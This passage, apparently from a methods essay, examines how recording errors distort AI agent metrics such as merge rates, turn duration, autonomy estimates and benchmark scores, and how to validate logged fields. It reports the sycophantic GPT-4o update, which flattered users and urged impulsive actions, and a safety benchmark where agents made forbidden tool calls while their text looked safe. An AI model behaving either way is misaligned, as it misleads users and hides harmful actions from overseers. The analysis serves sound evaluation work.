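The problem looks much smaller in recent data. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* searched for hidden acceptances among 707 unmerged requests it had labelled as non-fixes and found 20 possible cases (2.8%). Of the 482 issues with a known fix in its test set, 476 had a merged fix, and maintainers' comments confirmed that the fixes for the other six had gone in separately. These figures cover only requests linked to reported issues, so the rate could be higher for other requests.

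Even if the average error is low, it could be large in particular projects. If a project's maintainers always apply changes by hand, GitHub will show every accepted request as unmerged. An agent that works mainly in such projects would have a low merge rate however good its code was. Analysts can look for these cases as the study did, by checking whether a commit (a saved set of changes) closed the request, whether the request's commits appear in the project's main code, and whether a later commit in the main code refers to the request.

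## Run time, approvals and ratings in deployment data

GitHub has no record of code that Codex users discard before opening a pull request, but the company that runs the agent may have one. Product logs can also record how long an agent worked, whether the user approved its actions and whether the user stopped it. They rarely record whether the agent succeeded, so companies infer autonomy, trust and success from other fields, or ask a language model to judge them.

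Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to measure how much independence people give agents. The interactions came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from its API, where it sees single requests from thousands of customers' agents and can't reliably group them into sessions.

### Turn duration

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic uses the length of a turn as a proxy for autonomy, but calls it imperfect.

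The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

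Very different events can produce the same duration, as in these three invented turns.

| What happened | Model working | Tools running | Waiting for the user | Turn duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reorganised a large program | 40 min | 5 min | 0 min | 45 min |
| Claude made a small fix and ran a slow set of tests | 3 min | 42 min | 0 min | 45 min |
| Claude requested permission while the user was at lunch | 3 min | 2 min | 40 min | 45 min |

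Only the first turn involved a hard task. The third would last 45 minutes only if the clock keeps running during a permission request.

Slow tools probably matter a lot in the longest turns. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that the 4.9% of Claude's tool calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 92% of its total tool run time. For Codex, the figures were 3.1% and 61%. The same request could therefore produce a much shorter turn on a faster computer. Anthropic acknowledges this and mentions a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly.

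Changes in who uses the product can also move the figure. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic offers as one reason for the decline. Suppose new users contribute half of all turns but none of the very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the figure falls to what used to be the 99.8th percentile, even though established users behave as they did before. An influx of beginners could also hold the median steady while experienced users' turns got longer.

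Other companies define run time differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses Claude Code logs, defines a turn as a sequence of interactions "bounded by human input". If clicking "approve" counts as input, a task with five approvals becomes several short turns.

OpenAI adds up the hours of all its agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, or almost two agents running around the clock. If an agent divides a ten-hour job equally among ten subagents working in parallel, its turn duration falls from ten hours to one, while the total agent hours stay at ten. An analyst could therefore infer a sharp drop in autonomy from turn duration but no change from total agent hours.

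Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile run time was about 42 minutes then. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, since an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

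### Automatic approval

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. It attributes the gradual increase to growing trust, and partly to users changing a default that did not suit them.

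Automatic approval can also be a sign of caution. A developer may run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage anything important, and see no need to check each step. Another may be tired of the prompts, or have copied a colleague's settings. All three sessions look the same in the log. Manual approval is just as ambiguous, because someone who approves requests without reading them appears to be supervising every action.

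The increase with experience might occur without any user changing their behaviour. Anthropic's curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time, so the far end of the curve contains only very heavy users.

Suppose heavy users approve automatically in 42% of their sessions and light users in 18%, and neither rate changes over time. If one new user in ten is heavy and everyone has the same number of early sessions, the starting rate is 20.4%. By 750 sessions only heavy users remain, so the rate is 42%. This matches the published pattern without anyone becoming more trusting. Following the same heavy users from their first session would show how much of the increase comes from experience.

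### Interruptions and human involvement

A turn counts as interrupted if the user stops Claude while it is working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary.

This is plausible, but users could also interrupt more often without paying closer attention. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but with prompts off, the same user may interrupt the agent instead. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. If users interrupt at a constant rate and a turn of a certain length has a 5% chance of interruption, a turn twice as long has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²). That alone could account for the difference if experienced users' turns were about twice as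 long.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if they have the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Interruptions show that some users are watching, but not how many of the 91% of turns without an interruption anyone watched.

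Anthropic had to estimate human involvement in API traffic, so it asked Claude to judge each of 998,481 sampled tool calls from its context. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls overall, 87% of those for the simplest tasks, and 67% of those for highly complex ones. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none.

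In the misclassification formula, sensitivity was close to 1 and specificity was lower. If specificity were 0.8, for example, a recorded 73% would correspond to a true rate of about 66%. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds, but they apply only to human involvement that Claude could detect in the context of a call. Anthropic also notes that a customer may have people review the agent's work later, which the call would not show.

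The sample also counts each tool call separately, so an agent that edits files 200 times has 200 times the weight of one that sends a single message. The 73% is therefore a share of tool calls rather than of agents or customers.

### OpenAI's estimates of tasks completed unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

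OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explained how the company made such estimates. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a case, judged whether each task had succeeded. The report excluded tasks whose outcome could not be discovered and those the classifier was uncertain about. It grouped the remaining tasks by how long a person was estimated to need and counted how often people intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

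Success and human time are therefore both estimates. No log could contain the time a human would have needed without the agent, because nobody did the task that way. Logs contain the messages researchers sent while an agent was working, but a message may be a correction, an answer to the agent's question or a new request, and somebody has to decide which of these count as interventions.

Other studies of real use fill the same gaps with model estimates. *SWE-chat* (2026) has language models rate the success of coding sessions from 0 to 100. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses automated classifiers to estimate how long Codex tasks would take people without AI.

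Estimating even the time people actually spent requires strong assumptions. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) tried to reconstruct it for an autonomous coding project from the length of the agent's replies, an assumed reading speed and an assumed share of text read. Its logs missed thinking, reading and terminal work outside the agent's software. A simple program also sorted the operator's requests into categories, and a review of 49 requests changed the category of 30. The study deliberately picked long and ambiguous requests for the review, so the program's error rate on typical ones is probably lower.

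Leaving out uncertain cases widens the range of possible success rates, as missing grades do. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September rules may no longer apply exactly. But if the November rates still exclude uncertain tasks, and these were 30% of the total in both March and October, the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks could have been from 16% to 46% in March and from 32% to 62% in October. Because these ranges overlap, the increase is convincing only if the excluded tasks were similar in both months, which is likely but not certain.

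OpenAI cautions that a change in what researchers delegate could also raise the success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If an organisation delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the activities for which agent use had grown notably since January. Data on monitoring's share of the two-to-four-hour tasks could show how much this affects the rate.

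Anthropic's internal measure differs from OpenAI's, so the two percentages can't show which company's agents are better. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. An engineer could finish the rest, whereas OpenAI's rate excludes tasks that needed help. The denominators also differ, since the 26% is a share of all such work and OpenAI's 46% is a share of what researchers chose to delegate.

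Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's estimates to challenge forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares the length of tasks, measured by the time a human would need, that agents complete 80% of the time. Benchmark scores imply a length 33 times that in OpenAI's internal data. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real work is far messier.

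Part of this gap is probably real, but an 80% threshold is very sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier misses 15% of true successes and makes no other mistakes, an agent has to succeed 94% of the time to reach a recorded 80%. If it misses 25%, even a perfect agent reaches only 75%. Without the classifier's error rates, nobody can tell how much of the factor of 33 comes from messy work.

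### Thumbs-up ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed.

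ChatGPT records a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only if the user chooses to click. The unrated answers aren't a random subset, just as patients whose doctors don't order a laboratory test aren't. OpenAI read the ratings as a sign of whether an answer was good, which they often are. It says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

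A thumbs-up turned out to partly measure whether the answer pleased the user at that moment. A user may click thumbs-up on an answer that encourages them to quit a job on impulse, long before finding out whether the advice was good. In its first account, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has not separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

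Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of sound answers, 30% of unsound answers that don't flatter them, and 85% of unsound answers that do. One model gives sound answers 70% of the time and never flatters. Another gives sound answers 60% of the time, and all its unsound answers are flattering. If users rate every answer, the first model gets a thumbs-up for 65% of its answers and the second for 82%. The worse model scores 17 points higher because flattery lowers the specificity of the rating from 0.70 to 0.15.

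The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, but they were weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then used ratings to check it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

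### When trends are informative

Deployment data come from real use and are far larger in scale than benchmark data. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, compared with 21,730 episodes on HAL. Deployment data also show how often people interrupt an agent and which jobs they give it, which can't be learned from a fixed set of tasks.

Some conclusions also hold despite the ambiguity of the fields. Slow tools and waiting only lengthen a turn, so the median of 45 seconds means that Claude worked for 45 seconds or less in half of all turns.

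The main argument for using these data is that they can show trends correctly even when the levels are wrong. Error rates that stay constant over time normally make a change look smaller without reversing it, just as equal error rates make a gap between agents look smaller. If they shrank the change by a fifth, OpenAI's recorded rise of 23 points would mean a true rise of about 29 points.

This defence fails if the recording process changes along with the agents. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, which probably shortened some turns without changing how much users trusted Claude. New users and a different mix of tasks can have similar effects. A company can apply a new classifier to old sessions, but it can't observe how February's users would have worked with March's settings.

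The defence also fails once a company trains a model to improve the metric, because training can change the relationship between the metric and what it stands for. If GPT-4o's ratings rose over time, the trend alone wouldn't show whether its answers had improved or it had learned to please people.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of that 0.8%. Anyone deciding how many such actions need a human check would need to know Claude's error rate, because a smooth monthly trend does not show whether the percentage itself is accurate.

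## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much they matter

The table compares the main cases from health records, official statistics, benchmarks, GitHub and product logs. An error is "even" if it was about the same size in all the groups compared.

| Field | Usual reading | Recording rule | Even? | Direction | Size | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell test | The patient's health | A clinician ordered a test | No, depends on how worried the clinician was | Varies | Timing predicted survival better than results for 118 of 174 kinds of test | Modelling timing and results separately |
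| Covid-19 death, England 2020 | Covid-19 killed the person | Death at any time after a positive test | No, Scotland had a time limit | Too low in spring, too high in summer | 2,086 deaths in July, or 574 with a 28-day limit | Reading the rule |
| Police-recorded crime | Crimes that people reported | An officer decided to record it | No, varied by offence and year | Too low | 19% of reported crimes missing | Auditing reports, comparing with a survey |
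| HAL reward | The agent solved the task | Grader's verdict if the episode formally ended, otherwise zero | No, 98% of one scaffold's episodes graded and 51% of the other's | Too low | 13 points | Replaying stored actions |
| HAL cost | Money spent | Usage added up over all spans | No, depends on scaffold and provider | Too high | Double in 70 of 133 runs | Comparing all spans with root spans |
| `input_tokens` | All input | OpenAI includes cached text, Anthropic doesn't | No | Too low for Claude | 21 instead of 188,107 in one call | Reading documentation, checking sums |
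| HAL action list | What the agent did | Every action the environment executed | No, only graded episodes affected | Too many actions | 68% of 2,334 records | Matching the list with raw model outputs |
| Re-graded telecom score | An old run under a new grader | Replay, without the customer's tools if the agent's name is unfamiliar | No, four files affected | Too low | 59 to 82 points | Re-grading under several versions |
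| Requested model | The model that answered | The name in the request | No, depends on provider and prompt | Varies | 11 of 24 reseller endpoints mismatched | Checking the response field, sending test questions |
| Closed pull request | The agent failed | A person or script closed it without merging | No, Devin's were more often idle or superseded | Too many failures for Devin | 16 of the 17 points between Devin and Codex | Reading a sample of requests |
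| Turn duration | Autonomy | Time until Claude stops | Unknown | Probably too high | Unknown | Anthropic stated the limits itself |
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The user chose to click | Probably not, favours flattering models | Too high for flattery | Unknown | Seeing how the model behaved after release |

No row has an error known to be even. This doesn't show that recording errors are usually uneven, because researchers are more likely to notice and write up an error that changes an ordering. If HAL had doubled every cost, the cost ranking would have been correct and the error might still be undiscovered.

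The errors also don't all run in the same direction, so an analyst can't correct for them by discounting every logged metric. In most rows, people found the problem only by checking lower-level records or a separate source. Loke and Heneghan needed only the written rule for counting Covid-19 deaths, because the flaw was in the rule itself.

### Four sources of error

Most of these errors have at least one of four sources. Software may record a missing value as if it were a real result, as HAL's harness did when it gave ungraded episodes a reward of zero. One name may have several definitions, as `input_tokens` does. An entry may come from something other than its supposed author, as when TAU-bench's grader wrote to the agent's action list. Or people may select which cases get recorded, as doctors do when they decide who needs a blood test.

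Several cases have more than one source. HAL's graded episodes were also a filtered group, because grading required a transfer to a human or a sign-off from the simulated user, so an analyst can't simply drop the ungraded ones. In HAL's cost column, a wrapper library wrote a second copy of each usage record, and the two copies had different meanings, since one described a single call and the other everything inside the parent span.

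Pull requests have all four problems. Codex users discard bad results before opening a request. Reviewers sometimes fix the agent's code before a merge. If a maintainer copies the changes into the project by hand, `merged_at` stays empty and analysts count the pull request as rejected. Each tracker also defines the merge rate differently.

The cases differ in how much missing information an analyst can recover later. Liu could grade HAL's missing episodes because the harness had kept the agents' actions. Logs don't contain results for blood tests that nobody ordered or code that Codex users threw away, so estimating those errors requires outside evidence.

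Turn duration fits none of the four. Even if Claude Code timed every turn correctly under a single definition, turn duration would still be a poor measure of autonomy, because slow tests lengthen a turn just as hard work does.

### Liu's argument that more errors exist

Liu expects undiscovered errors of this kind to outnumber the discovered ones because the errors are silent, they arise from components that are each reasonable on their own, and the conditions that produce them are common.

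Liu calls an error silent when the software raises no exception and produces a believable number. HAL's three errors fit this definition, and even the gap between its two airline scaffolds had a plausible explanation. τ²-bench fits it less well. Its re-grading command printed a warning for every failed call in the telecom files, and anyone who knew the old score would have noticed the fall from 99% to 17%. Its developers announced the banking correction, so that change was not silent. In all four cases, though, a reader who saw only the final number could not have detected the problem.

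The claim that each component was reasonable is partly a matter of judgement. Adding up usage over all spans is a natural way to catch every call. Liu thinks a code review of any one component would probably have passed it, but nobody has tested this, and some of the choices seem questionable. NVIDIA's grader already runs the reference actions in a separate environment. τ²-bench's command recognised only one solo agent's name, although the same repository contained files from another, which is an ordinary bug. Liu's conclusion doesn't depend much on this premise, because careless errors would exist elsewhere too. The premise matters more for the claim that careful teams also make such errors.

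Liu points out that interactive benchmarks grade an episode when it ends, that new scaffolds bring new ways for an episode to end, and that any leaderboard that logs calls through a wrapper library can have nested spans. Similar errors could therefore occur in many places, but these points don't show that they do. A harness can prevent missing grades by running the grader whenever the agent stops, whatever the reason.

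The four cases are also less independent than they seem, since three involve benchmarks from one company, Sierra. Liu could check only leaderboards that publish enough data. Both of the two checked had errors, but that is weak evidence of how common such errors are. Even if Liu had chosen them at random, both would have had errors about 5% of the time if only 22% of leaderboards did. Two leaderboards also can't show the typical size of an error, or anything about companies' private evaluations. Liu acknowledges that the expectation is based on mechanisms, not a survey.

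It seems very likely that at least five more errors exist somewhere, which is enough to outnumber Liu's four. Showing that a typical leaderboard score is badly wrong would take much stronger evidence.

### Evidence from 50 repositories and 12 papers

The broadest evidence beyond Liu's two leaderboards comes from Masters and colleagues, who audited 50 repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Their examples include three ways of handling an unreadable verdict from a language model acting as judge. One of OpenAI's evaluation libraries can assign the lowest available score. Another OpenAI program labels the answer "not attempted" and leaves it out of the accuracy figure. VisualWebArena drops the whole task from the results.

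This supports Liu's claim that the conditions are common. But the audit examined code, and code that mishandles crashes does no harm in a run without crashes. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories to cover certain categories rather than at random.

How missing submissions are counted affects some published results. Two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 tasks and Agentless for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out of each scaffold's total. The choice of rule changes the gap by 2.3 points but not the order.

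Masters and colleagues then scored other stored results under different rules. On HumanEval and GPQA, which test single answers to coding and science questions, scores moved by no more than one point. On TAU-bench they moved by 16.9 points, and whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on whether the grader compared final databases or tool calls. This fits Liu's view that agent evaluations are more exposed than question-answering tests. But even on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 with one program and 48.8 with another, because the programs used different prompts and extracted answers differently. Many of these discrepancies come from defensible rules, whereas Liu's main cases are mistakes in applying a rule or keeping the record.

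Poor documentation makes such differences hard to trace. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report that they found two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon of reading still didn't know which to cite. They then examined 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving each up to one point for disclosing the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures.

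The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older static tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute the gap to the scaffold and environment score, which applies only to agent papers. Their figures contradict this, because the agent average would be slightly lower without that score, at 0.36.

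One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, so the audit is a pilot. It also measures disclosure, not correctness. Poor disclosure would make an error hard for outsiders to find, but it doesn't show that there is one. HAL disclosed a cost for every row, but many of those costs were wrong.

Measured error rates from other benchmarks don't establish how much these cases matter. The wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found came from faulty graders and tasks, not from logging. *ProbeAgent* attributes only 3.1% of failures to the harness, which suggests that harness errors can be rare in some test suites.

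### Whether log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent evaluation without reading its logs. People who use scores to decide whether to deploy an agent assume that the score reflects ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent does no harm along the way. Two runs with the same outcome can differ in all three respects.

A reanalysis by Masters and colleagues found that, in the GAP safety benchmark, 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (21%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the agent visibly refused the harmful request. A score based on the text alone would have passed all 1,002.

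The main evidence that Kirgis and colleagues offer is their review of TAU-bench Airline. They measured success with pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task on all of five attempts. For T tasks, with *n* attempts and *c* successes on each,

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *c*. Removing the 25 tasks in which they found errors raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

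The doubling is weaker evidence of flawed tasks than it appears. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which stronger agents did relatively worse. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was only about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing any 25 tasks with a rate that low would have nearly doubled the average, even if the tasks were sound but very hard. The stronger evidence is the manual check of each task and the earlier work of Cuadron and colleagues, who found many of the same errors and released a corrected version of the benchmark.

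The 40.0% also isn't an estimate of what agents would score if someone repaired the tasks. Their average over all 50 could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the 25 repaired tasks the agents solved.

Recording errors can greatly affect pass^5 because it requires five recorded successes. If a log omits one success in ten at random, an agent that always solves a task has a recorded pass^5 of only 59% (0.9⁵).

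Logs and the labels that models assign to them also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing a language model's labels with human ones, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the model's instructions. Two models labelled Dong and colleagues' 150 episodes and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. Kirgis and colleagues also recorded their runs with HAL's harness, whose airline archives mix the grader's actions with the agent's, but their manual check makes this unlikely to explain their result.

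Some errors could have been suspected without the logs. The graded fraction alone would have cast doubt on HAL's 13-point gap, but finding that the real gap was about zero required the logs.

### Better benchmarks and open logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks alone aren't enough, because even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) adds that a single human review isn't enough for a benchmark's lifetime. It cites SWE-bench Verified, which was reviewed but later lost favour for evaluating the strongest models.

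HAL's missing grades are a clearer counterexample, because better tasks would not have made the grader run. Kapoor and colleagues had built HAL's harness partly to prevent such bugs. But the objection does apply to many other errors. In a manual check of 20 of *ProbeAgent*'s test environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, and better design would have prevented these errors.

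Published logs also need independent checking. Liu could not have found HAL's errors without the released trajectories, but anyone who reran HAL's code would have got the same doubled costs. Somebody had to decrypt the archives, which HAL encrypts to keep test material out of training data, and recompute the numbers independently. This is impossible for most agent research, because most public releases keep only the final outputs, as Masters and colleagues found.

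### How HAL's maintainers responded

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive, which makes them the best-supported of Liu's findings. Sierra's maintainers had not replied about TAU-bench or τ²-bench by 3 November.

According to HAL's notices of 5 October, the cost error varies across rows, and Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool Calling's.

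The archives and the published costs had not changed by 3 November. HAL had archived its code repository in July, which may explain why the maintainers added notes instead of new figures. Recalculated costs would still differ from the real bills because HAL's costs ignore caching discounts, according to its pages, including *TAU-bench Airline*.

HAL has published a corrected score before, on its page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, where agents try to reproduce scientific papers. The grader gave the top agent 77.78%, and manual validation raised that to 95.5%. The percentages imply 45 tasks, so about eight verdicts changed. No other agent on the page has a manually validated score. If the grader was too strict with those agents as well, the corrected score exaggerates the top agent's lead.

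### When rough rankings hold up

Liu accepts that leaderboards still work as rough guides, because none of the errors changes which generation of models appears stronger. Grading every airline episode left 303 of 351 pairwise orderings unchanged, and the banking correction left 132 of 136 unchanged. Costs in HAL's airline table run from $0.31 to $180.49, a factor of almost 600, so readers can still tell which agents are very cheap even if some costs are doubled.

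Whether a particular comparison holds up depends on how the true gap compares with the difference in recording errors:

logged gap = true gap + (error for A − error for B)

The difference in errors accounted for almost all of the logged gap between HAL's two airline scaffolds. Comparisons between successive generations of models are safer because the true gaps are usually larger. But HAL lists scaffolds separately and plots cost against accuracy, which encourages comparisons between close scores, where these errors distort the results most.

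An error can also matter when nobody is comparing agents. Suppose an airline requires a score of 40% on the 41 tasks before it will try out an agent. It would reject Generalist with GPT-5 on the published 34%, although the agent scores 43% once every episode has a grade. In a test of dangerous abilities, an error of that size could keep a model's score below the level at which its developer adds safeguards.

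## How to validate a field and correct a metric

Epidemiologists and government statisticians check records in a fairly settled order. They find out how each value gets into the record, compare a sample of values with better evidence, estimate how often the record is wrong, and then correct the result or work out how wrong it could be. An analyst can do the same with agent logs. Some steps are easier than with medical records because software can replay an episode.

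### Write down the recording rule

The analyst must first decide whether the log suits the question. *A framework for evaluation of secondary data sources for epidemiological research* (Sørensen, Sabroe and Olsen, 1996) lists seven considerations: how completely the source registers individuals, how accurate and complete the data about them are, its size, the period it covers, its accessibility and cost, its format, and whether it can be linked to other sources. How much each one matters depends on the study. HAL's airline archives are large and free, but their reward field was inaccurate for one scaffold. Linkage mattered most there, because Liu needed the raw model outputs to work out which episodes the grader had reached.

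Statisticians who use other organisations' records can follow the UK Statistics Authority's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015). *Universal Credit statistics*, a quality report on British welfare data, lists the toolkit's four areas: how the supplier collects the data, how the statistician and the supplier communicate, what the supplier checks, and what the statistician checks. The Authority expects more evidence when quality problems are more likely or the public interest is greater, on a scale from no assurance (A0) to comprehensive assurance (A3). By that standard, a leaderboard that companies use to choose agents needs more checking than a chart for one engineering team. The toolkit's tip "Don't trust the safeguards" also applies to HAL's shared harness.

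The rule for how a field gets its value should come from the code rather than from the field's name. It should cover the event that triggers the field, the procedure that sets its value, the value stored if that procedure never runs, and any other code that can write to the field. HAL's airline reward is zero if the grader never runs, so writing down its rule would have shown, before anyone looked at the data, that a zero might not mean the agent failed.

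*The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) is a reporting guideline for medical researchers. It says they should list every code and algorithm they used to classify outcomes, describe how they cleaned the data, and show how they selected their records. If they can't publish a list because a company owns it, they should explain that. The equivalent for an agent evaluation would be to publish the exact version of the grading code, the script that adds up the tokens, and the number of episodes dropped at each stage. RECORD covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still use an invalid field.

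### Test the rule on known outcomes

Next, the analyst runs the software on a few episodes where the correct value is already known. Four scripted episodes would have been enough to find two of the problems with TAU-bench Airline scores on HAL.

| Scripted episode | Correct reward | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task, ends with a stop marker | 1 | 1 |
| Solves the task, ends with an unanswered closing message | 1 | 0 |
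| Changes the wrong booking, ends with a stop marker | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing when it should explain a refusal, ends with a stop marker | 0 | 1 |

The second episode exposes the missing grades, and the fourth exposes the credit given for doing nothing. A cost field needs a similar test. The analyst sends one call through each wrapper library and compares the logged tokens with the provider's record of that call.

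An analyst's checking tools need tests too. Liu re-graded Claude Opus 4.5's banking results under the official version of the grader and got a pass rate of 24.74%, the same as the official figure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, by Sungbin Im, shows how an untested tool can fail. Im gave some of the agents a safeguard, a model that checked each database change before the agent made it. The safeguard received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode an order's status began at character 950, so the safeguard kept rejecting a legitimate change. Im later found that the software that prepared episodes for human reviewers also cut text off, and fixed it before they started. Otherwise the reviewers might have judged long episodes without the evidence they needed.

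### Choose a reference standard

To measure a field's error rates, the analyst has to compare it with a more accurate source. *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data* (Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues) distinguishes a gold standard, which has no errors and rarely exists, from a reference standard, which only has to be more accurate than the field. The provider's bill could be the reference for an agent's cost, and the raw model outputs could be the reference for its actions. A reference for success is harder to find, and people often ask a language model to judge it.

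Im tested an LLM judge based on GPT-4.1 mini on 2,160 airline and retail episodes from τ²-bench. The judge read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's native scoring, which compares each episode with the reference solution, on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand, without seeing the model's name, the answer key or any automatic verdict. The table shows how often each method matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, estimated for all 2,160 episodes. The "write check" uses no model and only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

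| Method | Matched the human label | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |

The judge was consistent mainly because it passed about 96% of all episodes. Two judges that each passed a random 96% would agree about 92% of the time, so its consistency is very weak evidence of its validity. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11 of these episodes, which native scoring and the write check both failed.

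Native scoring is the better reference here, but it still differed from the human labels in 18% of episodes. The human labels are not fully reliable either. Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers agreed about the task in 84% of episodes and about whether the agent had followed the policy in 65%. A clearer definition and a second round raised agreement on policy compliance to 74%. No automatic method judged compliance better than a rule that labels every episode compliant, which would match the final human labels in 69% of episodes. Validating a "policy followed" field would first require a narrower definition, probably one policy clause at a time, as Im suggests.

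A reference standard should also be independent of the field. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, the labelling form showed human labellers the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards the judge's verdicts and makes the judge's error rates look lower than they are.

### Draw the validation sample

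The way an analyst picks records determines which error rates the sample can estimate. Ehrenstein and colleagues describe three designs.

| How the analyst picks episodes | What the sample can estimate |
|---|---|
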